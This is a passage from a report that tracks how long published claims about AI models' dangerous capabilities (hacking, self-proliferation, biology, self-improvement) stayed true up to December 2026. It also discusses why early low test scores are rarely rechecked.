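Developers' ratings of their own models are split. In its 2025 report, Google rated Gemini 2.5 Pro below the company's critical levels for machine learning research, although the model's best attempts beat the best solutions by human experts in two cases. According to FutureSearch, Google still listed those levels as not reached for Gemini 4 Argon in autumn 2026. In July 2026, OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models below High in self-improvement, but it rated GPT-6.2 Astra High that November.

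### How long the claims lasted

| Claim | Date | Status in December 2026 | How long it has lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 is no better than existing hacking tools | March 2023 | Out of date | At most 40 months |
| Models struggle with long hacking challenges | December 2023 | Out of date | At most 24 months |
| Agents are not close to most self-proliferation tasks | December 2023 | Out of date | About 24 months |
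| Models add little to written biology work | January 2024 | Out of date | At most 25 months |
| Engineering is easier to automate than ideas | August 2024 | Still true | 27 months so far |
| AI will not match a top virology team until after 2030 | Months before April 2025 | Wrong, possibly from the start | A few months at most |
| Google's models are below its critical levels for AI research | Mid-2025 | Still true, by Google's own rating | At least 15 months |
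| Models do not substantially help novices in the laboratory | February 2026 | True of mid-2025 models, untested since | Unknown |
| OpenAI's best model is below Critical in hacking | July 2026 | Out of date | Under 2 months |
| OpenAI's best model is below High in self-improvement | July 2026 | Out of date | At most 4 months |
| AI cannot yet match a recent human research idea | October 2026 | Still true | 2 months so far |

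Claims from 2023 and early 2024 lasted about two or three years, while two of those from July 2026 lasted less than four months. Part of the difference is due to timing, because a claim from July 2026 that has already expired cannot have lasted more than five months. The claims also differ in kind. In 2023, developers were describing models far from serious danger, while in July 2026 OpenAI was arguing that a model already rated High in hacking had not reached the next level.

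Almost none of these claims appears to have been false when it was made, and the one doubtful case is a forecast rather than a test of an existing model. This record is better than that of predictions of AI's limits, but it may make the claims look more accurate than they were. To show that a 2024 claim about GPT-4 was false, someone would have to retest that model with better prompts and tools and find the ability. Researchers have little reason to do this once a stronger model is out, and companies withdraw old models, so most such errors would never be found. Models with downloadable weights remain available, so anyone could run the dangerous-ability tests of 2024 on that year's open models, using 2026 harnesses, and count how many of the original low scores stay low.
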